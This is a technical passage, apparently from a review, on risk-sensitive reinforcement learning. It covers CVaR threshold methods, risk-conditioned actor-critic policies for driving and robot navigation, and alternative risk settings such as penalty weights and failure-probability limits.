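Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, prove that a single policy with the threshold as an input, combined with a search over starting thresholds, can come as close as desired to the best static CVaR at any level. The impossibility result applies to policies that track a risk level, so it does not rule out this approach. Godbout and Durand describe threshold methods as limited to one starting risk level, but that limit applies only when the solution is computed from a single starting threshold.

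Lim and Malik describe a threshold search that alternates between finding the best policy for a threshold and resetting the threshold to that policy's α-quantile. This search can get stuck in the two-step example at α = 0.45. With a threshold of 3, the best policy takes the certain 3 after a bad start. Its 0.45-quantile is also 3, so the threshold doesn't change and the CVaR stays at 3, although a threshold of 8 would give about 3.6. Trying a grid of thresholds avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the grid's range for each problem.

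### Making thresholds work with neural networks

A threshold makes learning harder because the policy has to experience the same situation with many different amounts still needed to reach it. Lim and Malik tried to avoid this by learning one return distribution per state and action for all thresholds, and using the threshold only to choose actions. They prove that the best policy is a stable solution of their method only under restrictive conditions, including that this policy depends on the state alone. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that it is unknown whether training reaches that solution, and points out that errors in the learned distribution carry over into the threshold.

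Ávila Pires and colleagues made the threshold an input to the critic. They tested this on a 4-by-4 grid with two goals. The safe goal was worth 1. The riskier goal was worth 3 and was better on average, but the cells around it subtracted 2 from the reward half the time. They trained 30 agents and ran each at several risk levels without retraining. At low α the agents went to the safe goal, and as α rose they went to the riskier one more often.

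Some runs earned nothing, which is poor at any risk level. Errors in the predicted returns sometimes made every action appear to have no shortfall, so the agent moved at random. Meanwhile, repeated division by γ raised the threshold until no return could meet it.

The same team also found a way to get more from each recorded run. The threshold usually doesn't affect how the world responds, so one can give a recorded run a different starting threshold and recalculate the later ones. This relabelling was essential when they trained an agent to reach chosen scores in the game Pong. It largely answers the worry about repeated experience, though the agent still failed at high target scores, which the team attributes to a lack of useful data.

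The policy also receives no feedback until the run ends. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that a newer method published the same year has this problem too. Return capping avoids it by rewarding each step for progress towards the threshold, with no reward for return beyond it. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) extends the threshold approach to other risk measures that weight the quantiles differently.

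A common way to train for CVaR is to run the policy many times and learn only from the worst fraction α of runs. With 20 runs and α = 0.1, this uses two runs and wastes the other 18. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second training signal that aims to raise individual quantiles below α and can use every run. Hau and colleagues proved that a quantile, unlike CVaR, allows a correct step-by-step search that tracks a risk level.

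For this second signal, the method updates the level during each run. It starts from a random level between 0 and α and looks up the return that the critic predicts at that quantile. After each reward, it calculates how much of that return is still needed. The new level is the lowest quantile at the new state whose predicted return is enough, so the level falls after good luck and rises after bad luck.

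In a maze where a shortcut crosses a cell with a very uncertain reward, the method quickly learned to take the longer, safer path at α = 0.1, while ordinary CVaR training failed to learn a reasonable policy. It was also the only method tested that learned to land a simulated spacecraft on the side without random rewards almost every time.

However, Luo and Delage use the changing level only during training. The finished policy takes only the state as input and is optimized for one fixed α, so it is a specialist policy. In each of their tasks, a cautious policy can succeed by always avoiding the same region, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where the right action depends on past rewards.

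### What a fixed α means to the user

Holding α at 0.1 throughout a run does not by itself make a policy optimise the worst tenth of runs. If the policy receives only the state and α, as in the navigation system of Choi and colleagues, and chooses actions by their future return, α controls only how cautious it is about the rest of the run. The setting may still be useful, but the user has to measure the worst tenth of whole runs to find out what it achieves, because a setting of 0.3 could give better returns in that tenth than 0.1.

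Adjusting α cannot always remove the difference. In the two-step example, a policy based only on future rewards takes the certain 3 in both situations when its α is set below about 0.71, and gambles in both when it is set higher. Its static CVaR at α = 0.5 is therefore 3 or 2.5, never 4, because it cannot treat a good start and a bad start differently.

With a threshold policy, the user sets α once and the software finds the starting threshold, which must then change after every reward even though α stays the same. If the user changes α partway through and the software computes a new threshold from the current state, this in effect starts a new run, and the original α no longer describes the whole run.

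The user also has to decide what counts as a run. For a delivery robot, the goal could be to improve the worst tenth of trips or the worst tenth of days. If a run is a day, the policy may take more risks in the afternoon because the morning went badly, just as the policy in the example gambles after earning 0. This may be acceptable for money but probably isn't for a vehicle that is running late. Treating each trip as a separate run would at least stop one bad trip from making the next one riskier.

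## Training one control policy over a range of risk levels

To train a single policy for many risk levels, a developer draws a new α at random for each training run and gives it to the policy as an extra input. Tang and colleagues used this method for a simulated car in 2019, and Choi and colleagues developed it further for a wheeled robot in 2021. In both systems, lowering α after training generally reduced collisions. But at α = 1, the car crashed far more often than one with an ordinary policy. The robot tests did not measure CVaR, so they cannot show whether one policy is as good as several policies trained for one risk level each.

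### The training loop

The method trains two networks together. The actor is the policy itself. It takes the state s and the level α and outputs an action, written π(s, α). The distributional critic takes the state, an action and α, and predicts the distribution of the return that follows, written Z(s, a, α). The procedure of Tang and colleagues goes as follows:

1. At the start of a run, draw α at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and keep it fixed until the run ends.
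2. At each step, let the actor choose an action and add some random noise to it, so that the system also tries things the actor would not have chosen.
3. Store the step in memory as (s, a, r, s′, α), where r is the reward and s′ the next state.
4. Draw a batch of old steps from memory and move the critic's prediction for each one towards a target distribution.
5. Compute the CVaR at level α of the distribution that the critic predicts for the actor's current choice of action.
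6. Adjust the actor's weights θ in the direction that raises this CVaR.

The target in step 4 is the reward just received plus the discounted distribution that the critic predicts for the next state:

$$r+\gamma\,Z(s',a',\alpha),\qquad a'=\pi(s',\alpha)$$

This lets the critic learn from single steps without waiting for a run to finish. Step 6 uses the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(s,\alpha)\;\nabla_a\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(Z(s,a,\alpha)\big)\big]$$

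The right-hand factor is the change in CVaR for a small change in the action, such as slightly harder braking. The left-hand factor is the change in the action for a small change in the actor's weights. Their product gives the direction in which to change the weights to increase CVaR.

The level α is therefore an input to the actor, the critic and the CVaR calculation. Without the CVaR calculation, training would not push the actor to behave differently at different levels. The critic needs α because the return from any state depends on how cautiously the actor behaves afterwards. The loop maximizes the CVaR of the return still to come from each state. Because of the time inconsistency described earlier, this can differ from maximizing the CVaR of the whole run.

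Drawing α evenly means that few training runs use low values. In the driving study, α ranged from 0.01 to 1 over 5,000 runs, so only about 450 runs had an α below 0.1 and about 50 had one below 0.02. Training at low levels also depends on rare events, and a small number of runs will include few of them. The network can partly make up for this with what it learns at neighbouring levels. A developer who mainly needs strong caution could also draw low values more often, for instance by drawing the logarithm of α evenly.

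### Why one ordinary critic is not enough

Tang and colleagues explain why α can't be left out of training and applied only during use. Training one ordinary policy with a distributional critic would take less computation, and the system could then pick the action with the best CVaR at whatever level the operator wants. But the critic's predictions describe taking an action now and following the trained policy afterwards, so they don't cover what would happen if the system stayed cautious.

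Suppose a car whose policy maximizes average return approaches a narrow gap in traffic. If the car keeps its speed, the return is 10 in nine runs out of ten and −50 in the tenth. If it brakes, the trained policy speeds up again a moment later and takes the same gap, so the return is 9 or −51 with the same probabilities. Keeping speed therefore looks better at every α. But braking and waiting for a wider gap would return 3 every time, which at α = 0.1 is far better than −50. The critic has no estimate for that plan because it learned from a policy that never waits.

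Repeating the comparison at every step helps only when a single action determines the outcome. The car in the driving study chose a new acceleration every 0.4 seconds, so later choices could undo the effect of almost any one action. The predicted distributions for different actions would therefore be very similar.

Zhang and colleagues describe a navigation system by Lin and others that is trained without regard to risk and adjusts its risk sensitivity only at deployment. Such a system can still reject an action that is dangerous in itself, such as steering straight at an obstacle, but it is less suited to dangers that can be avoided only by a sustained change of behaviour.

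### A Gaussian critic for driving

The critic of Tang and colleagues outputs the mean Q and variance V of the return for each action, and treats the return's distribution as Gaussian. The CVaR of a Gaussian has a simple formula, which saves a great deal of computing because training needs a CVaR for every step in every batch, each at its own α.

The mean follows the usual rule, Q(s, a) = r + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]. The paper derives a matching rule for the variance, which simplifies to

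$$V(s,a)=\gamma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',a')\big]+\text{Var}\big[Q(s',a')\big]\Big)$$

The variance combines uncertainty about which state comes next with the uncertainty that will remain at that state. Training reduces the sum of the squared errors in the mean and the standard deviation. For two bell curves, this sum is the squared Wasserstein distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

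The critic's estimates were sensible in a sample left turn. The predicted standard deviation rose as the car moved towards the path of an oncoming vehicle, peaked when the car was in front of that vehicle and fell quickly as it completed the turn.

A bell curve can still give an inaccurate estimate of the risk from a rare disaster. Policy A from the earlier example, which returns 10 nine times in ten and −50 otherwise, has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 18. The table compares its exact CVaR with that of a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation.

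| Risk level α | Exact CVaR of A | CVaR of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −10.4 |
| 0.1 | −50 | −27.6 |
| 0.02 | −50 | −39.6 |

The bell curve makes A look too dangerous at α = 0.5 and much too safe at α = 0.1. Tang and colleagues defend using it by arguing that the collision penalty limits the losses, so the distribution has no long lower tail for a bell curve to miss. This only partly resolves the problem, because A's losses are also limited and the error at α = 0.1 is still more than 22 points.

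### An error in the printed formula

For a Gaussian, the correct formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=Q-\frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\sqrt{V}$$

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a position. The driving paper instead prints the coefficient of √V as φ(α)/Φ(α), which treats α as a position on the horizontal axis, but α is a share of the runs.

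| α | Printed coefficient | Correct coefficient | Level at which the printed coefficient would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.79 | 2.42 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.75 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 1.16 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.84 |

The last column is Φ(α). If the training code contained the same error, settings from 0 to 1 covered only true levels from 0.5 to 0.84. The settings would still be in the right order, because the printed coefficient also falls as α rises. But the setting labelled 0.02 would really have optimized roughly the worse half of outcomes, and α = 1 would still have been slightly cautious. The levels in the driving results are therefore safest to read as relative settings, not as values to copy into another system.

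*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) reuses the Gaussian critic to limit the harmful tail of a safety cost, and it gives the correct coefficient. The coefficient has a plus sign because higher costs are worse.

The paper's justification for the actor update also has a gap. Its proof assumes that the policy always takes the same action in a given state and that the same next state always follows. If rewards depend only on the state and action, every run from a given state then returns the same amount. CVaR equals the average return at every α, so there is no risk to avoid. The proof therefore doesn't cover the driving simulator, where other cars behaved at random. The update may still work well there, but the support for it comes from the experiments.

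Tang and colleagues tested the idea without any of these approximations in a small experiment with a choice between a fast lane, with higher but more variable rewards, and a slow lane. They searched the possible policies by brute force and estimated each one's CVaR from 1,000 simulated trials. The best policy stayed in the slow lane at low α and moved to the fast lane as α approached 1.

### The driving tests

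The main tests used the unprotected left turn and the highway merge described earlier. The network received the positions, headings and speeds of the nearest vehicles, while a conventional controller steered. When the car came near, other drivers would randomly yield, ignore it or speed up. This made the danger hard to foresee, which gave the critic real uncertainty to learn.

Tang and colleagues first tried to make driving safer by raising the collision penalty, for example from −50 to −1,000. The resulting policies were so conservative that they often did not attempt the manoeuvre. When the policy took α as an input and the penalty stayed at −50, the car took longer to complete its manoeuvres as α fell, for reasons such as waiting for wider gaps.

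The table shows results from 100 trials per condition. The altered conditions had faster traffic, denser traffic or both. The driving system builds on DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which maximizes the average return. D4PG adds a distributional critic but also maximizes the average.

| Policy | Left turn, training conditions: collisions | Left turn, altered: collisions | Merge, altered: collisions | Merge, altered: completed |
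|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| α = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0–1% | 5–11% |
| α = 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| α = 0.6 | 2% | 0–3% | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| α = 1 | 15% | 15–26% | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG | 0% | 6–20% | 1–5% | 95–99% |
| D4PG | 2% | 1–5% | 8–14% | 86–92% |

The left turn gave the strongest result. At each of the three lowest risk levels, the car made 700 turns, including those in training conditions, without a collision. This is compatible with a true collision rate of at most about 0.4%. DDPG looked just as safe in training conditions but crashed in up to a fifth of its turns when traffic changed.

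The poor performance at α = 1 is harder to explain. At that level the policy should maximize the average return, as DDPG does, but under training conditions it crashed in 15% of left turns, while DDPG crashed in none. With 100 trials each, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The printed formula can't explain it either, because it would have made the policy at α = 1 slightly more cautious than DDPG. Perhaps the network learned poorly at the edge of the range of levels, or one small network could not perform equally well at all levels. The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

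Whatever its cause, this weakness at α = 1 affects how to measure the benefit of caution. Going from α = 1 to α = 0.3 removed all collisions from the left turn, but part of that gain only made up for the weakness, which ordinary training did not have. Comparing α = 0.3 with DDPG is fairer, and the gain under altered traffic is still large, with the collision rate falling from between 6% and 20% to zero.

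Results on the merging task were less favourable. At α = 0.02, the policy avoided collisions mainly by not merging. Even at α = 0.6, it completed fewer merges than DDPG in every altered condition, with at most 3 fewer collisions per 100 trials. No setting of α matched DDPG's completion rate. An operator who considers a collision far worse than a missed merge might still prefer 0.6, but few would have a use for 0.02.

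Tang and colleagues also ran their trained networks in CARLA, a separate driving simulator, without retraining. They chose places where the roads had a similar shape.

| Risk level α | Left turn: collisions | Left turn: completed | Merge: collisions | Merge: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 100% | 2% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 76% | 4% | 89% |
| 1 | 42% | 58% | 24% | 76% |

Low risk levels did well on both manoeuvres here, and the cautious car completed most of its merges. But the left turn had a 24% collision rate at α = 0.5, whereas α = 0.6 had led to at most 3% in the original simulator. So a setting found safe in one simulator can be quite unsafe in another.

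These experiments show that one network can learn a range of behaviour. They did not include networks trained for a single α, so they don't show how well a separate network would have done at each risk level.

### RC-DSAC and its quantile critic

Choi and colleagues made that comparison for a robot that drives around an office. They started from a method for training specialists, described in *DSAC* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which adds a distributional critic to soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions, which encourages exploration. Choi and colleagues' version, risk-conditioned distributional soft actor-critic (RC-DSAC), also gives the risk level to both the policy and critic networks as an input.

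Its critic does not assume a bell curve. It takes a fraction u as a further input and predicts the u-quantile of the return, q(u). To estimate CVaR, one draws K random fractions u₁, …, u_K between 0 and 1, multiplies each by α and averages the predictions:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}q(\alpha u_k)$$

At α = 0.1, the CVaR estimate averages only the quantiles at levels u below 0.1. For policy A, a well-trained critic of this kind would predict −50 for every u below 0.1 and 10 for every u above it. Its CVaR estimate at α = 0.5 would be close to the exact value of −2, whereas the bell curve gives −10.4.

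The critic learns quantiles by minimizing an asymmetric penalty on its errors. For the 0.1-quantile, the penalty is 0.9 times the error when the prediction is above the outcome and 0.1 times the error when it is below. The average penalty is smallest when nine times as many outcomes lie above the prediction as below it, which is the definition of the 0.1-quantile. Each outcome comes from the same recursion as before, a reward plus a discounted quantile from the next state.

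Tang and colleagues had rejected this approach because averaging over samples takes much more computation than using a formula. Later developers have often accepted the extra computation. *Every minute counts* (2026), which trains a controller for wind farm power, uses quantiles instead of a Gaussian so that the critic can represent lopsided and heavy-tailed distributions.

RC-DSAC also changed how the risk level enters the network. *Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation* (2021), NAVER LABS's own account of the work, explains that a plain number did not carry enough information for the networks to generalize well across levels. The method therefore converts α into a list of numbers of the form cos(πiα), for a series of whole numbers i. Components with a small i change slowly as α changes, so similar levels get similar values, while components with a large i separate levels that are close together.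 For example, 0.10 and 0.12 differ by only 0.02, but with i = 25 their cosines are 0 and −1.

### Stored and resampled levels

The driving system stores α with every step and reuses it each time it trains on that step. RC-DSAC discards the risk level under which it collected a step and draws a new one for each update. As with the relabelled thresholds described earlier, this is valid because the level affects what the robot does but not how its surroundings respond to a given action. One recorded step can therefore be used to train the networks at every level.

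Suppose the robot squeezes between two chairs during a run at α = 0.9. With a stored level, that step improves only the behaviour at 0.9, but with resampling it can also train the policy on what to do between two chairs at α = 0.1, when the robot would seldom go there by itself. This matters if the operator lowers α during a run, because a policy trained on stored levels could then face a situation that it has practised only at higher values of α.

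A drawback of resampling is that some of the training at low levels goes to situations a cautious robot would rarely enter. It also does not fully prepare a policy for changes in risk level during a run, because each recorded run still comes from behaviour at a single level. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier navigation methods for giving the policy little experience of such changes. Their method progressively varies the risk preference during training so that the policy is trained on different preferences within a run.

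### One policy against specialists

The robot had to follow a series of waypoints around walls and other objects. It sensed its surroundings with a range sensor and chose its forward and turning speeds. It earned reward for efficient progress and lost 10 points of reward for a collision. According to NAVER LABS, every agent trained for 5,000 runs of up to 1,000 steps each, in 500 randomly generated environments. The tests used 50 new environments, with 10 runs in each.

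Choi and colleagues compared the single policy with DSAC specialists, each trained for one risk level. They measured collisions and average return but not CVaR, which each policy was supposed to maximize, so the tests cannot show whether the single policy matched the specialists on that objective. NAVER LABS acknowledges that comparing the policies on CVaR would be natural.

The single policy learned the whole range of risk levels in 5,000 runs, as many as each specialist used for just one level, so replacing it with four specialists would have taken four times as many. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), however, argues that training across evenly drawn levels greatly increases the number of observations a system needs, which may be true for harder tasks.

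Training at a single low level can also reduce performance. In NAVER LABS's results, the specialist for α = 0.25 earned a much lower return than the other agents, apparently because it was over-cautious. When the single risk-conditioned policy was set to 0.25, it had fewer collisions and a somewhat lower return than at its higher settings. The difference likely arises because a cautious specialist learns mostly from its own cautious behaviour, while a risk-conditioned policy also learns from runs at less cautious levels. Yoo, Park and Woo (2024), in *Risk-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found that their conditioned policy did especially well against specialists on tasks that require exploration during training and caution afterwards.

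Some of the benefit came from the distributional critic rather than from caution. Plain SAC, which has no such critic, collided more than the distributional agents, and its return was similar to or lower than that of every distributional agent except the over-cautious specialist. Predicting a whole distribution may help a network learn useful features of its surroundings. Comparing a cautious distributional policy with an ordinary SAC policy would therefore overstate the benefit of caution, because part of the gain comes from the critic.

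The agents also drove a real robot along a 107.4-metre course through a cluttered office. SAC had 5 collisions in total, and every other agent had 0 or 1. The specialist for α = 0.25 was the slowest and weaved whenever it approached an obstacle. The trial supports the simulation results on that specialist and on SAC, but a difference of one collision is too small to rank the remaining policies or to show that adjusting the risk level works on a real robot.

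None of these agents was ready for everyday use. All of them averaged more than 0.15 collisions per run in the simulated comparison, a rate NAVER LABS calls "disappointing" and attributes partly to low-cost sensors. Lowering α only selects among behaviours the policy can learn, so it can't help a robot avoid an obstacle it can't detect.

### What later work kept

A developer starting today would probably keep the risk input and the quantile critic, and choose the rest to suit the task. Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They drew the risk setting evenly at random along with the walking command and gave it to the policy as a plain number. This worked without a cosine embedding, so evidently not every task needs one.

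They replaced SAC with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which learns from fresh runs of the current policy instead of a large memory of old ones. In a test without risk aversion on simulated rough terrain, standard PPO reached an average return of 27.9 and their distributional version reached 27.6. DSAC reached 21.1 and did not learn to walk properly. Because PPO compares the current policy with the one that produced the data, it has to keep each run's risk setting and cannot resample it as RC-DSAC does.

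PPO strengthens actions that turn out better than expected. To make it sensitive to risk, Schneider and colleagues changed what counts as expected. For a single step, the comparison is

$$\delta=r+\gamma V_\alpha(s')-V_\alpha(s)$$

where V_α(s) is the risk-adjusted value of the return distribution that the critic predicts from state s. In standard PPO, it is the predicted average. Under a cautious setting, an action that leads to a state with a small chance of a fall therefore looks worse than expected, even if the robot happens not to fall this time.

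In this system, the CVaR version earned clearly less return than one with a risk measure that gives some weight to every part of the distribution. Schneider and colleagues suspect that training was less stable because CVaR ignores all outcomes above the α-quantile. They trained only one policy of each kind, so the result is weak evidence against CVaR in general, but it fits the earlier point that CVaR training makes little use of good runs.

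The real robot was told to climb steps of two heights, using the better-performing measure. On the 41-centimetre step, at the most cautious setting, it refused in 6 of 7 attempts and failed in the other. At the neutral and risk-seeking settings, it tried every time and always failed. On the 27-centimetre step, it succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts at the risk-seeking setting, 2 of 8 at the cautious setting and 1 of 8 at the neutral setting. Refusing was sensible at the higher step but usually a missed opportunity at the lower one. Success did not rise steadily with boldness, though with only 8 attempts per setting, one or two lucky climbs could change the order.

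Yoo and colleagues kept the resampling of levels and extended the input to a much wider family of risk measures, and Liu and colleagues have since applied the risk input to language models. Other developers still prefer separate policies. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) keeps a set of policies for a four-legged robot, each with its own α, and selects among them during use. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) trains separate investment policies from recorded market data. Each additional policy requires more computing but no new interaction with the market, so a risk-conditioned policy would lose one of its main advantages, which is reducing that interaction.

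## Risk settings other than a CVaR level

Instead of a CVaR level, a policy's adjustable input can be a penalty weight, a limit on the probability of failure, or another rule for weighting good and bad returns. A penalty weight is the easiest to add to an existing system, and a failure limit is the easiest to explain to an outsider. A general weighting curve covers the widest range of preferences but requires the most complicated training setup.

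### The weight of a penalty

To make a penalty adjustable, the developer draws a weight w for each training run, multiplies the collision penalty by w, and gives w to the policy as an input. An ordinary critic that predicts only the average return is enough. Take policy A again, which returns 10 in nine runs out of ten and −50 in the tenth. If w multiplies the loss of 50, A's average is 9 − 5w, so policy B, which always returns 3, has the higher average once w exceeds 1.2. Raising the weight can therefore cause the same switch from A to B as lowering α.

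But the policy still maximizes an average, so only the average number of collisions counts. At any penalty weight, a robot that collides once in every run gets the same average penalty as one that collides ten times in one run out of ten and never in the others. CVaR at α = 0.1 would rank the second robot far lower.

Choi and colleagues included a penalty-weight policy in their simulated navigation tests. The penalty for a collision was normally 10 points, and they sampled its weight between 0.1 and 2 during training. They tested a narrow sensor, which covered only a wedge in front of the robot, and a sparse sensor, which covered all directions but with large gaps between readings. The table shows averages over 500 runs.

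| Setting | Narrow: collisions | Narrow: return | Sparse: collisions | Sparse: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 1 | 1.60 | 494 | 1.23 | 491 |
| Penalty weight 1.5 | 1.50 | 492 | 1.17 | 492 |
| Penalty weight 2 | 1.58 | 488 | 0.81 | 506 |
| CVaR, α = 1 | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |

Doubling the weight on the collision penalty cut collisions by a third with sparse sensors, without lowering the return, but made no real difference with narrow sensors. The narrow result may only mean that the weights were too small. A run with those sensors earned about 490 points with 1.6 collisions, so doubling the penalty took away only another 16 points, about 3% of the return. The robot could have avoided more collisions with narrow sensors, since the CVaR policy did, although that policy earned a somewhat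 lower return.

A very large weight can make a policy refuse the task, as happened when Tang and colleagues raised their collision penalty from 50 to 1,000. Under their reward formula, a left turn completed in 50 steps earns about 28 points, and never completing it earns 0. Trying the turn is therefore better than waiting only if the chance of a collision is below 36% with a penalty of 50, or below 2.8% with a penalty of 1,000. An untrained car probably crashes much more than 2.8% of the time, so it may learn to stay put before it has learned to turn safely. Tang and colleagues give no figures for these policies, and each policy had a fixed penalty, so this is weak evidence about adjustable weights. A low α can also lead to refusal, as it did on the highway merge.

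Schneider and colleagues tried two adjustable rewards on their simulated four-legged robot. The first multiplied the reward for following the commanded speed by a number between 0 and 2. At 0 the robot earned nothing for following the command, and it stopped walking. The second treated the separate parts of the reward at each step as different possible outcomes and gave more weight to the low ones or the high ones. This version could learn only within a small range of settings, and its runs often ended early. Both earned clearly less than the policy with a distributional critic, though the comparison uses only one training run per method. Schneider and colleagues point out that the parts of a reward interact. For example, a heavy penalty on motor effort can prevent the robot from ever learning that walking increases its reward.

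Penalty weights are more useful when an operator cares about several things separately. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot policy that takes as input a list of weights for goals such as speed, efficiency and distance from people. The system works out the weights from feedback in ordinary language. A user can ask the robot to keep further from people without slowing down in an empty corridor, a request that a single α can't express.

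### A limit on the probability of failure

An operator may find it more natural to say "at most a 10% chance of a collision" than to choose α. In *Risk Conditioned Neural Motion Planning*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) trained a policy that takes such a limit, Δ, as an input. It maximizes the average reward while trying to keep the probability of any collision during the run at or below Δ.

The method adds a second critic to soft actor-critic. This risk critic estimates the probability R(s) of a collision from the current state onwards, using the recursion

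$$R(s)=p(s)+(1-p(s))\,\mathbb{E}[R(s')]$$

where p(s) is the probability of a collision at the current step. The factor 1 − p(s) is there because a later step can cause the first collision only if the robot has avoided one so far. Many earlier planners simply add up the risks of all the steps, which overstates the total. With a 1% risk at each of 100 independent steps, the sum is 100%, but the true probability of a collision is 63%.

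During training, Huang and colleagues draw Δ at random between 0 and 1. They add a penalty to the actor's objective whenever the risk critic's estimate exceeds Δ:

$$\lambda\,\max\big(R(s,a)-\Delta,\;0\big)$$

The penalty applies only when the estimated risk exceeds the limit, so it does not push the policy to be safer than the operator asked. The policy can still exceed the limit if the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty. In the first experiment, λ was 10, so exceeding the limit by 0.1 incurred a penalty of only 1 point.

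The method as printed also has a weakness in that the policy receives Δ but the risk critic does not. The probability of a later collision depends on how cautiously the policy will behave, so without Δ the critic has to learn something like an average over cautious and bold behaviour. This would tend to make its estimates too high for low limits and too low for high ones.

The first test used a simulated square maze, 10 metres on each side, with one obstacle between start and goal and random disturbances to the robot's position. The baseline was Iterative Risk Allocation, an older planner that divides the total limit among the individual steps.

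| Limit Δ | Older planner: actual risk | Older planner: path | Learned policy: actual risk | Learned policy: path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 8.20 m | 0.055 | 8.04 m |
| 0.2 | 0.051 | 8.04 m | 0.125 | 7.75 m |
| 0.3 | 0.071 | 7.93 m | 0.242 | 7.52 m |

The learned policy stayed within every limit, took shorter paths than the older planner, and planned in about 0.01 seconds instead of 0.16. But its paths were shorter almost entirely because it used more of the permitted risk. At an actual risk of 0.071, the older planner's path was 7.93 metres, and the learned policy's results suggest that its path would be about the same length at that risk. The learned policy is still better for an operator who has accepted a 30% risk and wants the speed that risk allows.

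In a second maze, with a simulated car that had to steer and accelerate, the actual risks were 0.076, 0.142 and 0.214 for the same three limits. Both mazes had fixed obstacles, and Huang and colleagues tested the policy in the same maze where it had trained. The results therefore don't show whether a limit would hold in an unfamiliar place.

A failure limit and a CVaR level mean different things, and setting both to the same number can lead to opposite choices of policy. Policy A fails in exactly one run in ten, so it meets a failure limit of Δ = 0.1, and its higher average makes it preferable to B. At α = 0.1, however, A's CVaR is −50, which makes B strongly preferable.

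The limit also does not depend on how bad a failure is. This matters little for a task with one clear kind of failure. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends value-at-risk, the quantile counterpart of a failure limit, for such tasks. A failure limit suits an investment fund less well, since losing 10% and losing everything may both count as failures.

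*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that some systems can't be deployed without a bound on the probability of a catastrophe, and that shaping the reward is often impractical in such cases. It notes that financial institutions frequently use CVaR as a conservative substitute for such a bound. If the average over the worst 5% of runs stays above the failure line, at most 5% of runs can fall below it. But a policy can fail in at most 5% of runs and still have a worst-5% average below the line, so the substitute rules out some policies that meet the original limit.

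Developers can also withhold a policy until tests indicate that its failure probability is within the chosen limit. The method in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) accepts a policy only if an upper confidence bound on that probability is within the limit, and otherwise returns "unresolved". Smaller limits require more test runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails in at most 1% of runs takes about 300 runs with no failures, and an adjustable policy needs such evidence at each setting that someone will use.

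### A limit on average cost

A related input limits the average cost of unsafe behaviour instead of its probability. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots that incurred a cost for leaving a safe area or going too fast. The researchers collected data at cost limits of 20, 40 and 60, then tested the policy at thirteen limits from 10 to 70.

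The method splits an action's value into one part that depends on the situation and another that depends on the limit, which helps it estimate values for limits it has not trained on. It then calculates the best mix of actions within each limit and trains the policy to imitate that mix.

Across five tasks, this policy exceeded its limit by an average of 0.2 to 3.1. When Yao and colleagues simply gave the limit to the network as an extra input, the average excess was 2.8 to 23.7. Blending the actions of the two nearest specialists worked on some robots but failed badly on others, with an excess of up to 48. Risk-conditioned policies usually train on levels from the whole range, while the network with the extra input was trained on only three limits, so its poor result does not carry over directly to them.

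A limit on average cost also permits rare disasters. A robot can meet an average of 20 by incurring a cost of 20 in every run, or 2,000 in one run out of a hundred and none in the rest. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar objection about single actions, and proposes converting the remaining budget into a cost limit for each step.

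### Other ways to weight the return distribution

CVaR gives equal weight to every quantile below α and none to the rest. A distortion risk measure can spread the weight differently. One way to define it uses a function ψ that replaces each quantile level u with another level:

$$\int_0^1 q\big(\psi(u)\big)\,du$$

For CVaR, ψ(u) = αu, which scales all levels into the range from 0 to α. Three other families are common in this research, each with its own setting, written c here.

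The power-law measure uses

$$\psi(u)=1-(1-u)^{1/(1-c)},\qquad c<0$$

At c = −1, the weight falls in a straight line from 2 for the worst outcome to 0 for the best. At c = −2, it starts at 3 and falls faster. More negative settings are more cautious, but good outcomes still get some weight.

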